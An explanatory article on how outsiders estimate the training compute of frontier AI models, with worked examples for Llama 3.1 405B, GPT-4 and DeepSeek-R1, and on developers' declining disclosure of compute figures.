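# Why the training compute of frontier AI models has become harder to estimate from outside

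## How do outsiders estimate the compute used to train an AI model?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The notation 1e25 FLOP means 10^25 operations. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates that the largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5e26 FLOP. It also estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

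Outsiders want to know a model's training compute because it helps predict what the model can do. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) showed that a model's error in predicting text follows a power law, falling as training compute rises, provided that neither the model's size nor its data limits it. When a developer doesn't publish the compute figure, outsiders have to estimate it from public information, such as papers, reports about hardware or the model's behaviour. This has become harder for the most advanced models since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023.

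Most outside estimates come from Epoch AI, whose database covers more than 3,200 systems going back to 1950. Researchers use these estimates to separate progress due to scale from progress due to better algorithms. Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute*, which urges developers to publish the figure themselves, lists this use first. Forecasters also extrapolate from the estimates. Regulators have written thresholds of 1e25 and 1e26 FLOP into their rules, so an estimate can indicate whether a law applies to a model.

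### What goes into the count

A language model handles text as tokens, short strings that are often a word or part of one. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the Llama 3 models it released that year, reports that their tokenizer averages 3.94 characters of English per token. A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and the biggest models have hundreds of billions of them. In a dense model, every token passes through all the parameters. A sparse model, usually a "mixture-of-experts" model, sends each token through a small part of the network, and the parameters in that part are called active parameters.

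Training begins with pre-training, traditionally by far the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. All later training is called post-training, and it includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts at a task, called rollouts, and a grader scores them. The training software then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For Llama 3, Meta chose simpler post-training methods over reinforcement learning algorithms, which its team considered less stable and harder to scale.

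A model's final training run consists of the stages that directly produce the released version. Development compute includes that run plus small experiments, failed runs and versions that are never released. For example, Meta chose the size of its flagship Llama 3 model by first training a series of small models, with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, on compute budgets between 6e18 and 1e22 FLOP. These models count toward development compute but not the final training run, because none of them is part of the released model. The largest of their budgets was less than a three-thousandth of the flagship's, but these experiments informed only one decision. Studies of how much money models cost must also decide whether to include experiments, and *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) accounts for hardware, energy and staff in both experiments and training runs.

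Outside estimates of compute nearly always cover only the final training run. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, Epoch AI's guide to the subject, recommends counting the training of the final version and leaving out the trial runs, partly because developers seldom report them. This is a choice of definition, so someone who preferred to count development compute could agree with Epoch on every fact about a model and still get a larger number. Compute figures can therefore be wrong or differ either because people don't know a quantity or because they know it but disagree about whether to count it.

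### Counting the operations

One way to estimate the final run needs only the size of the model and the amount of text that went through it.

A single network layer with n inputs and m outputs has n × m weights. To compute one output, the chip multiplies each input by its own weight and adds up the products, which takes n multiplications and about n additions. Computing all m outputs therefore takes about 2 × n × m operations, or two per weight. Apart from some smaller terms, a language model's computation consists of a stack of such layers, so a forward pass through a model with N active parameters takes about 2N FLOP per token.

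Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change to reduce the model's error. It goes through the layers in reverse order and makes two calculations in each. One finds how the error depends on the layer's weights. The other finds how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which are the previous layer's outputs, so that the calculation can continue backwards. Each takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes about 4N operations per token. *CWM* (2025), a paper on an open-weight coding model, gives the same derivation in an appendix. Updating the weights adds almost no computation per token because it happens only once per batch, and a batch for the largest Llama 3 model held up to 16 million tokens.

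Adding the two passes together gives 6N per token, and hence the rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

If the developer runs the same text through the model twice, its tokens count twice. Kaplan and colleagues used this formula in 2020, and researchers still use it. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, applies it as the standard approximation to fifteen models. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), an analysis of how reasoning models run on parallel hardware, also keeps the 2:1 ratio of backward-pass to forward-pass compute. However, reinforcement learning also uses compute to generate rollouts, which the formula doesn't include.

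The estimate depends heavily on using active rather than total parameters. Trinity Large, one of the fifteen models in *ÜberWeb*, has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for any given token. With 17 trillion training tokens, the rule gives 1.3e24 FLOP. An outsider who knew only the total parameter count would get 4.1e25 FLOP, about 31 times too high.

A smaller omission concerns attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on the tokens before it. Comparing tokens with one another takes operations that involve no weights, and the number of these operations per token grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues dropped this term because it is small when the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token) is well above a twelfth of the length of the text. For longer texts, the term can be large. *Context Parallelism for Scalable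 Million-Token Inference* (2024) calculates that a forward pass of the largest Llama 3 model on a million-token text takes 8.1e17 FLOP for the weights and 4.1e18 for attention, five times as much. Pre-training mostly uses texts of a few thousand tokens, so the rule holds there.

An estimate that mixes two conventions for counting operations will be off by a factor of two. Chips usually carry out a multiplication and an addition as one fused instruction. Some software counts the pair as one operation, but chip makers count it as two when they advertise peak speeds, and Epoch AI follows the chip makers.

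### Counting the hardware

The other direct method ignores the model and looks at the machines:

training compute ≈ number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

The number of chips and the training time are often combined into a single figure, in chip-hours or chip-days. The manufacturer's data sheet gives the chip's peak speed, but an estimator has to choose the peak for the number format used in training, because a chip runs faster on numbers stored with fewer bits. NVIDIA lists the peak of its H100 chip as 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format BF16 and 1,979 trillion in the 8-bit format FP8. One chip name can also cover several products. The H100s in *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* were a version limited to 500 watts instead of 700, with a BF16 peak of 800 trillion operations per second.

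Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from their own memory or from other chips across the network, and because the work never divides perfectly among thousands of them. Epoch AI's database documentation gives 30 to 50% as the typical range for large distributed runs. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculates 49% for the 65-billion-parameter model in the first generation of Llama. Epoch AI's guide also cites figures outside the typical range, 25% for GPT-3 and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA.

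The guide's own example, Image GPT, an image model that OpenAI released in 2020, shows how much judgement this involves. OpenAI disclosed that the largest version took roughly 2,500 days of computing on one V100, an older NVIDIA chip. It did not disclose the number format or the utilisation, so Epoch AI made educated guesses for both. It assumed a 16-bit format, which has a peak of 125 trillion operations per second on that chip, reasoning that a large company training a large model would want the speed. It also assumed 30% utilisation. Multiplying 2,500 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 125e12 × 0.3 gives 8.1e21 FLOP.

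For this reason, Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can. An opinion piece in Communications of the ACM also describes counting operations as more accurate, but adds that hardware figures are often easier to get for models with complicated architectures.

### Llama 3.1 405B, worked both ways

Llama 3.1 405B is a good model to practise on because Meta disclosed the inputs to both methods. It is now a historical example. The *Llama 3.1-405B* page on Epoch AI's website ranks it 162nd of 240 models on Epoch AI's capabilities index, down from third of 67 when it was released in July 2024.

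The model is dense, with 405 billion parameters, and Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The operation count is short:

6 × 405e9 × 15.6e12 = 3.8e25 FLOP

Meta also reports 3.8e25 FLOP for pre-training, but this is little confirmation because Meta very probably used the same formula. The formula omits the attention term, which would add about 4% at the 8,192-token sequences Meta used for most of the run and bring the total to just under 4.0e25. NVIDIA's benchmarking page gives 2.17e16 FLOP for one training sequence of this model, which would come to 4.1e25 over 15.6 trillion tokens. The difference between these two totals is about what counting attention between every pair of tokens in a sequence would add, although a language model needs only half of those pairs because tokens don't attend to later ones.

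The hardware count is a better test because it starts from a different record. In its model card, the fact sheet that accompanies a release, Meta reports 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model. (On the 16,384 chips of the main configuration, that would be about 78 days of continuous running.) These were 700-watt chips working in BF16, so the peak is 989 trillion operations per second. At full speed they would have performed:

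30.84e6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 989e12 = 1.1e26 FLOP

Meta reports utilisation of 38 to 43%, depending on the configuration. At 40% the result is 4.4e25 FLOP, about 16% above the operation count.

Several things could account for the gap. Hardware faults and maintenance interrupted the run 466 times in one 54-day period, and Meta says somewhat over 90% of the time went into useful training. If the chip-hours include the idle time, the estimate based on them drops to roughly 4.0e25 FLOP. Meta also trained the model on about 800 billion tokens of longer texts towards the end of pre-training. If these come on top of the 15.6 trillion, as the paper's overview suggests, they would add as much as 3e24 FLOP to the token-based estimate. It is also unclear whether the chip-hours include fine-tuning. Mozilla's *Meta Llama 3.1 405B*, a repackaged release that reproduces the model card, includes Meta's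 statement that fine-tuning ran on production infrastructure also used for pre-training, but the table of hours does not separate the two. These uncertainties matter little because the two estimates are already so close.

The agreement makes the hardware method look slightly more reliable than it is. Developers calculate utilisation by dividing the operation count by what the chips could have done at peak in the same time, so an outsider who uses Meta's 40% is checking the operation count against an estimate partly derived from it. Without Meta's figure, the outsider would have had to assume a utilisation in the usual range of 30 to 50%, which gives 3.3e25 to 5.5e25 FLOP. The operation count still falls within that range, and a spread of that size is normal. When Epoch AI calculated both estimates for a few models where this was possible, they differed by no more than a factor of 1.7.

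### What each method needs

Both formulas multiply their inputs, so an error in any input changes the estimate by the same factor. For example, a token count that is three times too high makes the estimate three times too high.

| Input | Llama 3.1 405B | If the developer withholds it |
|---|---|---|
| *Counting operations* | | |
| Active parameters | 405 billion (all of them) | The total is a poor substitute in a sparse model: 31 times too high for Trinity Large |
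| Training tokens, repeats included | 15.6 trillion | Other models are a loose guide: those in *ÜberWeb* range from 1 to 36 trillion |
| *Counting hardware* | | |
| Chip-hours, or chips and duration | 30.84 million hours | The size of a cluster is no use without the length of the run, and the reverse |
| Chip model and version | H100, 700 watts | Confusing two versions of the H100 shifts the result by about a quarter |
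| Number format | BF16 | On an H100, FP8 has twice the peak speed of BF16 |
| Utilisation | 38–43% | Assuming 30–50% leaves a spread of 1.7 |

An experienced estimator can guess utilisation, and usually the number format, without adding much error. Parameters, tokens and chip-hours are harder to guess because they vary between models by factors of ten or more, and general knowledge of the field doesn't narrow them down enough. The operation count requires both parameters and tokens. If either is missing, estimators can use the hardware count instead, but only if they know how many chips trained that particular model and for how long.

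### How sure is an estimate?

Epoch AI gives the entries in its database one of three grades. Each stands for a 90% confidence interval, a range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten. "Confident" means that the truth lies within a factor of 3 of the estimate in either direction, "likely" means within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of about 31. The factors apply upwards and downwards alike, so the full ranges are wide. For an estimate of 3e25 FLOP they are:

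| Grade | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 1e25 | 9e25 |
| Likely | 3e24 | 3e26 |
| Speculative | 1e24 | 9e26 |

The grade depends on how much the estimator had to assume. An estimate is confident if the developer reports everything, or everything except utilisation, since the plausible range for utilisation is narrow. MedBERT, a small medical language model, gets the middle grade. Its developers reported training it for a week on a single V100, but not which number format they used or whether they used the chip's specialised matrix units. Those two gaps could change the estimate by a factor of 4. An estimate is speculative when the main inputs, such as the length of the run and the number of chips, are credible guesses, as they are for GPT-4, where Epoch AI had only second-hand reports.

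Each model gets a single confidence grade for its compute, parameters and dataset size. The grade reflects the least certain of the three, so the compute figure is sometimes more certain than the grade indicates. When a developer has disclosed too little for either direct method, Epoch AI can still infer compute by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute it knows.

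## What have developers stopped publishing about training compute?

Outsiders estimate a model's training compute from its number of parameters, the number of tokens it was trained on, the number of chips used and the training time, which only the developer knows first-hand. In 2020 OpenAI published the first two for GPT-3, its best language model at the time. In 2023 it published none of the four for GPT-4. Most developers of leading closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service, now publish none of them either.

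### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a full research paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020). The paper reports that the model has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Multiplying the two numbers together and then by 6 gives 3.15e23 FLOP, and an appendix explains OpenAI's own calculation. The paper also says that OpenAI used V100 chips in a cluster provided by Microsoft.

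The GPT-3 paper describes the data in enough detail to prevent the common mistake of assuming that a model was trained on its whole dataset exactly once. GPT-3's five sources of text contain 499 billion tokens in total. OpenAI used less than half of the largest source, a filtered crawl of the web, but made 3.4 passes through Wikipedia. An outsider who knew only the size of the dataset and assumed one pass through it would have overestimated the compute by a factor of 1.7.

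OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) does not disclose the model's training compute, size, hardware, dataset construction or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It describes GPT-4 as a Transformer, the standard design for language models, trained on public and licensed data and then with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

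OpenAI knew GPT-4's training compute, because one of the main results in its GPT-4 technical report depends on it. Shortly after training began, the team accurately predicted GPT-4's final error by fitting a curve to the results of much smaller models. The curve is L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is training compute, L is the error in predicting text, and c is the part of the error that no amount of compute removes. However, the published chart sets GPT-4's compute to 1 and gives the other models' compute as fractions of it. Readers can see that the smaller models used thousands of times less compute than GPT-4, but not how much any model used.

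OpenAI's documentation has become more scattered since *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which was a single document. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of the company's models, describes the documentation of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the GPT-5 models as a fragmented mixture of system cards, launch posts and model pages.

### Estimating GPT-4 without OpenAI's figures

Early guesses about GPT-4 could be very far off. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), which appeared in the same month as GPT-4, uses OpenAI's chart of GPT-4's error on a collection of the company's own code to estimate that the model had roughly 17 trillion parameters and 28 trillion training tokens. The calculation assumed that the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues still held and that code is about as hard to predict as ordinary language.

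Those figures would imply 2.9e27 FLOP, about 140 times Epoch AI's estimate. They would also require 20 times as many tokens as the largest dataset any developer had reported by then. The assumption about code may explain part of the excess, because code is more repetitive than prose and a model can reach a low error on it without being very large.

Epoch AI used the hardware method to arrive at an estimate of 2.1e25 FLOP. *Estimation*, a page of Epoch AI's database documentation, lists the result as "speculative" because the values for the chips and the training time were rough and came from second-hand reports.

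Taken literally, that grade allows GPT-4's compute to be anywhere from 6.8e23 FLOP, about twice GPT-3's compute, to 6.5e26 FLOP, more than Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. The compute estimate is probably more precise than this range suggests, because the grade also covers the parameter count and dataset size. In a separate list of models above 1e25 FLOP, Epoch AI grades GPT-4's compute "low-precision", the middle of three grades.

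Some estimates for other models rely on comparisons with GPT-4, so any error in the GPT-4 figure carries over to them. For example, Inflection AI said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which comes to 8.4e24 FLOP using Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4. Epoch AI entered 1.0e25 instead, because Inflection-2.5 outperforms Inflection-2, for which the developer had reported 1.0e25. Epoch AI also notes in its entry for Claude 3 Opus that the model's compute is similar to GPT-4's.

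### Which recent closed models have an estimate?

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP has 33 entries. Twenty-five have a compute figure, but Epoch AI cites the developer's announcement as the direct source for only one of those figures, Inflection-2's. The other eight have no figure, and Epoch AI included them because their performance and their developers' hardware suggest that they passed the threshold. It names another 22 models that it believes fall below 1e25 FLOP but can't confidently rule out.

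The closed models on the list that came out in 2025 show how uneven the evidence is:

| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Epoch AI's grade | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 4.6e26 | High-precision | Training time, hardware, statements by xAI and Elon Musk |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5e26 | Speculative | Comparison with other models |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4e25 | Low-precision | Benchmark scores |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0e25 | Speculative | Possible scale-up from Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
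| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4e25 | Low-precision | Anthropic's comments on cost |
| GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Veo 3 | None | Speculative | Performance and the developer's resources |

Epoch AI estimated the training compute of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from comments by Anthropic, which suggested that training had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Epoch AI converted this cost into a range of 1.1e25 to 1.0e26 FLOP and put its estimate near the middle on a logarithmic scale. It had no similar comments for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also declined to infer their compute from benchmark scores, because these reasoning models use extra compute when they answer questions, which raises their scores.

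Disclosure has been worse for 2026. An audit using Epoch AI's data as of August 2026, described below, found no compute figure for any closed 2026 model in its sample. In September 2026, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was still that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Another year of fivefold growth from Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP would put the largest run of mid-2026 at about 2.5e27 FLOP. Outsiders can't tell from the missing figure whether anyone has trained such a model and kept the number private.

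### The audit of 62 systems

The most detailed count of the missing figures comes from *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026). Costa set out to predict when AI systems would reach certain milestones, but concluded that the public data couldn't support the analysis without strong extra assumptions, so he audited the data instead.

His sample has 62 systems, 27 closed and 35 open-weight (models whose weights anyone can download). The cutoff date is 12 August 2026. For each system he recorded whether the public record contains an estimate of its training compute. He took the estimates mainly from Epoch AI and from a version of its data that the website Our World in Data publishes. He also recorded whether METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, had measured the system's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the system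 completes half the time.

Costa found compute estimates for 43 of the 62 systems. All 19 systems without one are closed. METR's time horizons exist for 26 systems, which are also all closed. Only seven systems have both. His totals imply the following breakdown:

| | Compute estimate | No compute estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, with a time horizon | 7 | 19 |
| Closed, without a time horizon | 1 | 0 |
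| Open-weight, without a time horizon | 35 | 0 |

In the table, every closed system without a compute figure has a measured time horizon. Researchers therefore know a good deal about what these models can do, but have no public information about the compute used to train them. The open-weight models in the sample have compute figures but no measured time horizons.

These proportions describe Costa's sample and may not hold for AI models in general. In a single-author preprint, Costa calls the sample an audit rather than a census and lists four known omissions. He chose systems partly because they had the records his original analysis needed, so the finding that all 35 open-weight models had a compute figure may partly reflect his selection. Selection is less likely to explain the finding about closed models, because he included important models whether or not they had a figure. The count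 of eight closed systems with estimates includes guesses as uncertain as the one for GPT-4, so developers probably published the figure for fewer than eight.

### How the gaps distort trend lines

Costa argues that the gaps in published compute figures are not random, because disclosure depends on the developer, whether the model is closed, and when it came out. All three are also related to how much compute a model used, so the missing figures could bias trend lines, whereas random gaps would only make them less precise.

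If closed developers stop disclosing training compute, a chart of the largest known training run over time can understate growth. In a hypothetical case, the largest closed run grows fivefold a year, and open-weight models use a tenth as much compute as the largest closed ones. Two years after closed developers stop disclosing, the largest run has grown 25-fold, but the largest known run, now for an open-weight model, is only 2.5 times as big as the record two years earlier. The chart would show growth of about 1.6 times a year instead of 5.

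Counts of models above a compute threshold also depend on what developers disclose. Epoch AI found that Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in its data above 1e26 FLOP, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. The projection covers only notable models whose compute Epoch AI can estimate, so a lower count could mean that developers are training fewer large models than projected or revealing less about them.

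Charts of capability against compute can include only models for which both quantities are known, which leaves seven in Costa's sample. Costa draws a line through these seven, but they cluster in time and don't represent the range of developers and designs. Newer models also benefited from better algorithms and data and often use more compute when answering, so the slope reflects these changes as well as training compute. Extending the line to the models of 2026 would assume that this mix of effects has stayed the same.

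Filling the gaps with compute estimates based on benchmark scores doesn't help researchers study how scores relate to compute. The estimates already assume such a relationship, so the results would partly reflect that assumption. Epoch AI tells users in its documentation to exclude these estimates from such studies. Costa proposes either using only models for which both quantities are known or explicitly modeling why some figures are missing.

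### Measuring the decline by company

Disclosure scores are another way to track the decline. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, nine of which concern computing hardware, energy and related matters. To earn the point for training compute, a company must state, to at least one significant figure, how much it used for the final model across all stages of training, and explain how it measured or estimated the amount.

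The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues found training compute to be one of the four most opaque topics, alongside training data, the use of models after release and their effects on the economy. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, for example, disclosed a training compute of 6.00e23 FLOP for the 2024 edition but no figure for 2025. Its total score in 2025 was still among the three highest.

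The fall in the average overstates the change in companies' behaviour. Wan and colleagues revised many of the indicators in 2025 and added companies that had never taken part. In 2024 every company submitted its own report, and several disclosed their compute there for the first time. In 2025 the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral. Companies that don't prepare a report tend to score lower, which may explain much of Mistral's 37-point drop. But Meta and OpenAI submitted reports in both years and still fell by 29 and 14 points. The compute indicators are also largely unchanged, so the revision can't explain much of the opacity about compute.

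Outsiders can sometimes estimate compute well even for a developer that scores low on the index. xAI tied for last place with 14 points, yet Epoch AI gives its own Grok-3 estimate the best of its three grades. It helped that xAI and Musk had talked publicly about the hardware and the training time, two of the inputs outsiders most need.

### Where disclosure has held up

Open-weight developers still publish enough for outsiders to estimate pre-training compute in most cases. Anyone who downloads the weights can count the parameters, so outsiders have to rely on the developer only for the number of training tokens.

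Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked how often developers provide it. They examined 41 releases from 17 model families, using 24 of the transparency index's indicators that concern pre-training. Of the 41 releases, 27 are open-weight models with limited information about how they were made. The other 14 are open-source models, whose developers also share training code and details of the data. ChatGPT drafted the scores and both authors checked each one, although the second saw the first one's decisions. The results for the indicators that matter most to a compute estimate were:

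| Releases that meet the indicator | Open-weight (of 27) | Open-source (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the training data | 23 | 14 |
| Number and type of chips | 9 | 10 |
| Length of the training run and chip-hours | 1 | 1 |
| Training compute, with the method of measurement | 0 | 2 |

The zero in the bottom row matters less than the results in the top row. Llama 3.1 fails the bottom-row indicator even though Meta published a figure of 3.8e25 FLOP, because Meta didn't explain how it calculated the number. An outsider who knows the parameter and token counts can estimate the compute by multiplying, without Meta's help. Open-weight developers do well in the top row, where the four releases that fail are Google's Gemma 3 and three from Mistral.

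Most open-weight developers, unlike Meta with Llama 3.1, don't publish enough for outsiders to estimate training compute from hardware. Outsiders therefore usually have to rely on the operation count, with no second estimate to check it against.

Even open developers are disclosing less in some respects. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases within a model family. The score fell in 11 pairs, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. On the compute indicators, they counted ten losses and six gains. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 out of 24 for its early models to 3 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DeepSeek-V3 met the indicator on chips, but V3.2 did not. OLMo 3, one of the most thoroughly documented models in the study, lost the points OLMo 2 had earned for training compute and for naming the compute provider.

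In this study, a loss means that the later release's documents don't meet a requirement that the earlier release's documents met. The developer hasn't necessarily withdrawn anything, and may have continued a practice without documenting it again. Still, someone estimating the new model's compute can't safely assume that the old details apply.

### Secrecy and accountability

OpenAI gave commercial and safety reasons for withholding details about GPT-4 in the same sentence, but they don't apply equally to every item it withheld. The commercial reason is simpler. A competitor who knew GPT-4's size, data and training method would have avoided a great deal of experimentation. Even the compute total is useful to a rival. Comparing it with benchmark scores shows how efficiently the developer turns compute into performance, and multiplying it by the price of computing gives a rough idea of what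 the model cost.

The safety reason is that details of how to build a powerful model could help other people build one, including people who would misuse it or take fewer precautions. But OpenAI said it planned to share more of the details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

Wan and colleagues argue that because a few developers make decisions that affect the whole economy, the public needs to know about those decisions to hold companies to account, limit harm and keep markets competitive. The legal thresholds are a more specific reason to disclose compute. If a developer keeps the figure secret, the public has to trust the developer's own view of whether the law covers it.

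Much of this disagreement depends on how much others can learn from a single rounded number. OpenAI listed compute together with architecture and data as if all three were equally sensitive, but from a total such as 2e25 FLOP, a would-be imitator learns only roughly how much compute to plan for, not how to divide it between parameters and tokens, where to find the data or how to keep the training run stable. The proliferation argument is therefore much weaker for withholding the total than for withholding the training method. The commercial argument still applies in part, because competitors can learn something about cost and efficiency even from a rounded total.

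Meta was open about Llama 3.1, but a company that gives its weights away has less left to protect. Companies also lose little by staying silent. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the 2025 index. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. The researchers don't expect market forces to bring more disclosure on many of the most opaque topics, and they ask whether governments should require it.

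## Why is reinforcement learning compute hard to estimate?

Until about 2024, an outsider who knew how many active parameters and training tokens a language model had could work out nearly all of its training compute. Developers have since moved part of their effort into reinforcement learning (RL), especially for reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. In RL, the model generates its training text during training, so there is no fixed dataset whose size a developer could report. The amount of text depends on settings that few developers publish, and the model doesn't necessarily learn from all of it.

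### One step of reinforcement learning

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, has published an unusually full account of its reinforcement learning (RL) process. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) covers the reasoning model R1 and R1-Zero, a version that DeepSeek trained from its pre-trained model DeepSeek-V3-Base using only RL.

A training step begins with rollouts, in which the software picks a set of questions and the model writes 16 answers to each, including its chain of thought. The answers differ because the software chooses each token partly at random.

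A grader then scores every answer. For a mathematics problem, a program compares the final answer with the known one and awards 1 or 0. For code, it runs tests. Requests for advice or creative writing have no such check, so for those DeepSeek trained reward models, separate networks that rate answers. The software compares each score with the others for the same question:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

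If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

Finally, the software updates the weights so that tokens in answers with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens in the other answers become less likely. The updated model then generates answers to the next questions.

### Counting the operations

A model with N active parameters needs one forward pass, or about 2N operations, for every token it writes, so generating G tokens takes 2NG. Learning from a token then costs the same 6N as in pre-training, because the training software has to repeat the forward pass to get its intermediate results. If the software learns from every token, the total is 8NG. If it keeps only a fraction f of them:

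RL compute ≈ (2 + 6f) × N × G

If a model with N parameters generates G tokens and learns from a fraction f of them, the total compute is (2 + 6f) × NG operations, which is 5NG when f is one half and 2.6NG when f is one tenth. An outsider who knows N and G but not f can therefore be wrong by a factor of four at most, as long as f is no higher than 1. Developers can push f above 1 by reusing rollouts for several updates. The error can also be much larger if the developer reports only the tokens the model learned from. Each of those takes (6 + 2/f) × N operations, which is 8N when the software keeps every token and 26N when it keeps a tenth.

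The formula leaves out the other networks. DeepSeek's software runs each rollout through an older copy of the model to stop the new weights from drifting too far, which adds about 2NG. A reward model of the same size, reading whole answers, would add up to 2NG more, and DeepSeek's reward models did have the same architecture as R1. An older algorithm, PPO, also trains a "value model" that predicts the score of an unfinished answer. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this network is usually about as large as the main one, so training it could add another 6NG. Two developers with the same N and G could therefore differ in compute by a factor of two because of the algorithm alone.

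### What outsiders can't see

G is the number of rollouts multiplied by their average length, and both vary widely. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) suggests that long reasoning took more than 10,000 tokens per rollout around the time of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It suggests over a million for tasks that take a person an hour or more, such as some software engineering. Both figures are rough guesses, because the leading companies don't usually publish rollout lengths. Going from 10,000 tokens to a million would multiply the compute by a hundred, even with the same number of rollouts.

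Long rollouts also increase the compute used for attention, which the formula omits. For DeepSeek-V3, Epoch AI calculates that attention takes as many operations as the weights once about 5,000 tokens precede the current one. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, this happens at around 50,000 tokens.

The fraction f depends on how hard the questions are for the model. When all 16 answers to a question get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Developers can drop these groups. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) calls this zero-variance filtering and includes it in its recommended recipe. A model that solves a question half the time almost never gets 16 identical scores, but one that solves it 99% of the time gets all 16 right in 85% of cases. With a 1% success rate, it gets all 16 wrong equally often. To estimate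 f, an outsider would need to know how often the model solves the developer's private questions, and that rate changes throughout training.

Scoring the model's answers also takes time and compute. Answer checkers and code tests run mostly on ordinary processors, so they add little to a count of AI-chip operations, but the chips may sit idle until the results arrive. DeepSeek says its rule-based scoring was slow enough that the company had to run it alongside other work. When a language model does the scoring, it also uses compute, and it may use more by writing out its reasoning before giving a score.

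Counting hardware avoids the problem of rollouts and discards, but the estimator has to guess utilisation, which is much less predictable in RL than in pre-training. To generate one token of one answer, a chip fetches the active weights from memory and does only about two operations with each. The software generates many answers at once so that each fetch serves all of them, but some answers are much longer than others, and chips can end up waiting for the last few. Learning from the answers uses the chips more efficiently because the software can process all the tokens of a finished answer together. An RL run's average utilisation therefore depends on how its time is divided between generating answers and learning from them.

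Assumptions about utilisation vary more for RL than for pre-training. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35% utilisation for pre-training on H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower connections. For RL, the main text gives 5 to 20% and the appendix 1 to 10%. Together, the two RL ranges span a factor of 20, compared with 2.3 for pre-training.

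### DeepSeek-R1: the estimate and the record

DeepSeek did not report R1's RL compute when it released the model in January 2025, so Epoch AI estimated it. The first paper's charts showed about 8,000 updates for R1-Zero and an average answer of about 4,000 tokens. The paper did not give the number of questions per update or answers per question, so Epoch AI took 1,024 and 64 from DeepSeek's earlier work. The calculation was:

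8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 ≈ 2.1 trillion tokens

2.1e12 tokens × 37e9 active parameters × 8 ≈ 6e23 FLOP

The 8 happens to match the formula above, but Epoch AI calculated it differently. It doubled the figure for generation to 4 to account for attention, added 4 for the backward pass, and left out the second forward pass. Pre-training DeepSeek-V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens had taken about 3e24 FLOP, so RL appeared to add about 20%.

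DeepSeek supplied the missing settings in September 2025, when the journal Nature published *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives both the settings and the chip-hours:

| R1-Zero | Epoch AI's estimate | DeepSeek's later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Weight updates | About 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Rollouts per update | 1,024 × 64 = 65,536 | 32 × 16 = 512 |
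| Total rollouts | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| Tokens per rollout | About 4,000 on average | At most 32,768, later 65,536 |
| Total tokens | 2.1 trillion | At most 0.21 trillion |
| Chip-hours | Not known | 101,000 on H800s |

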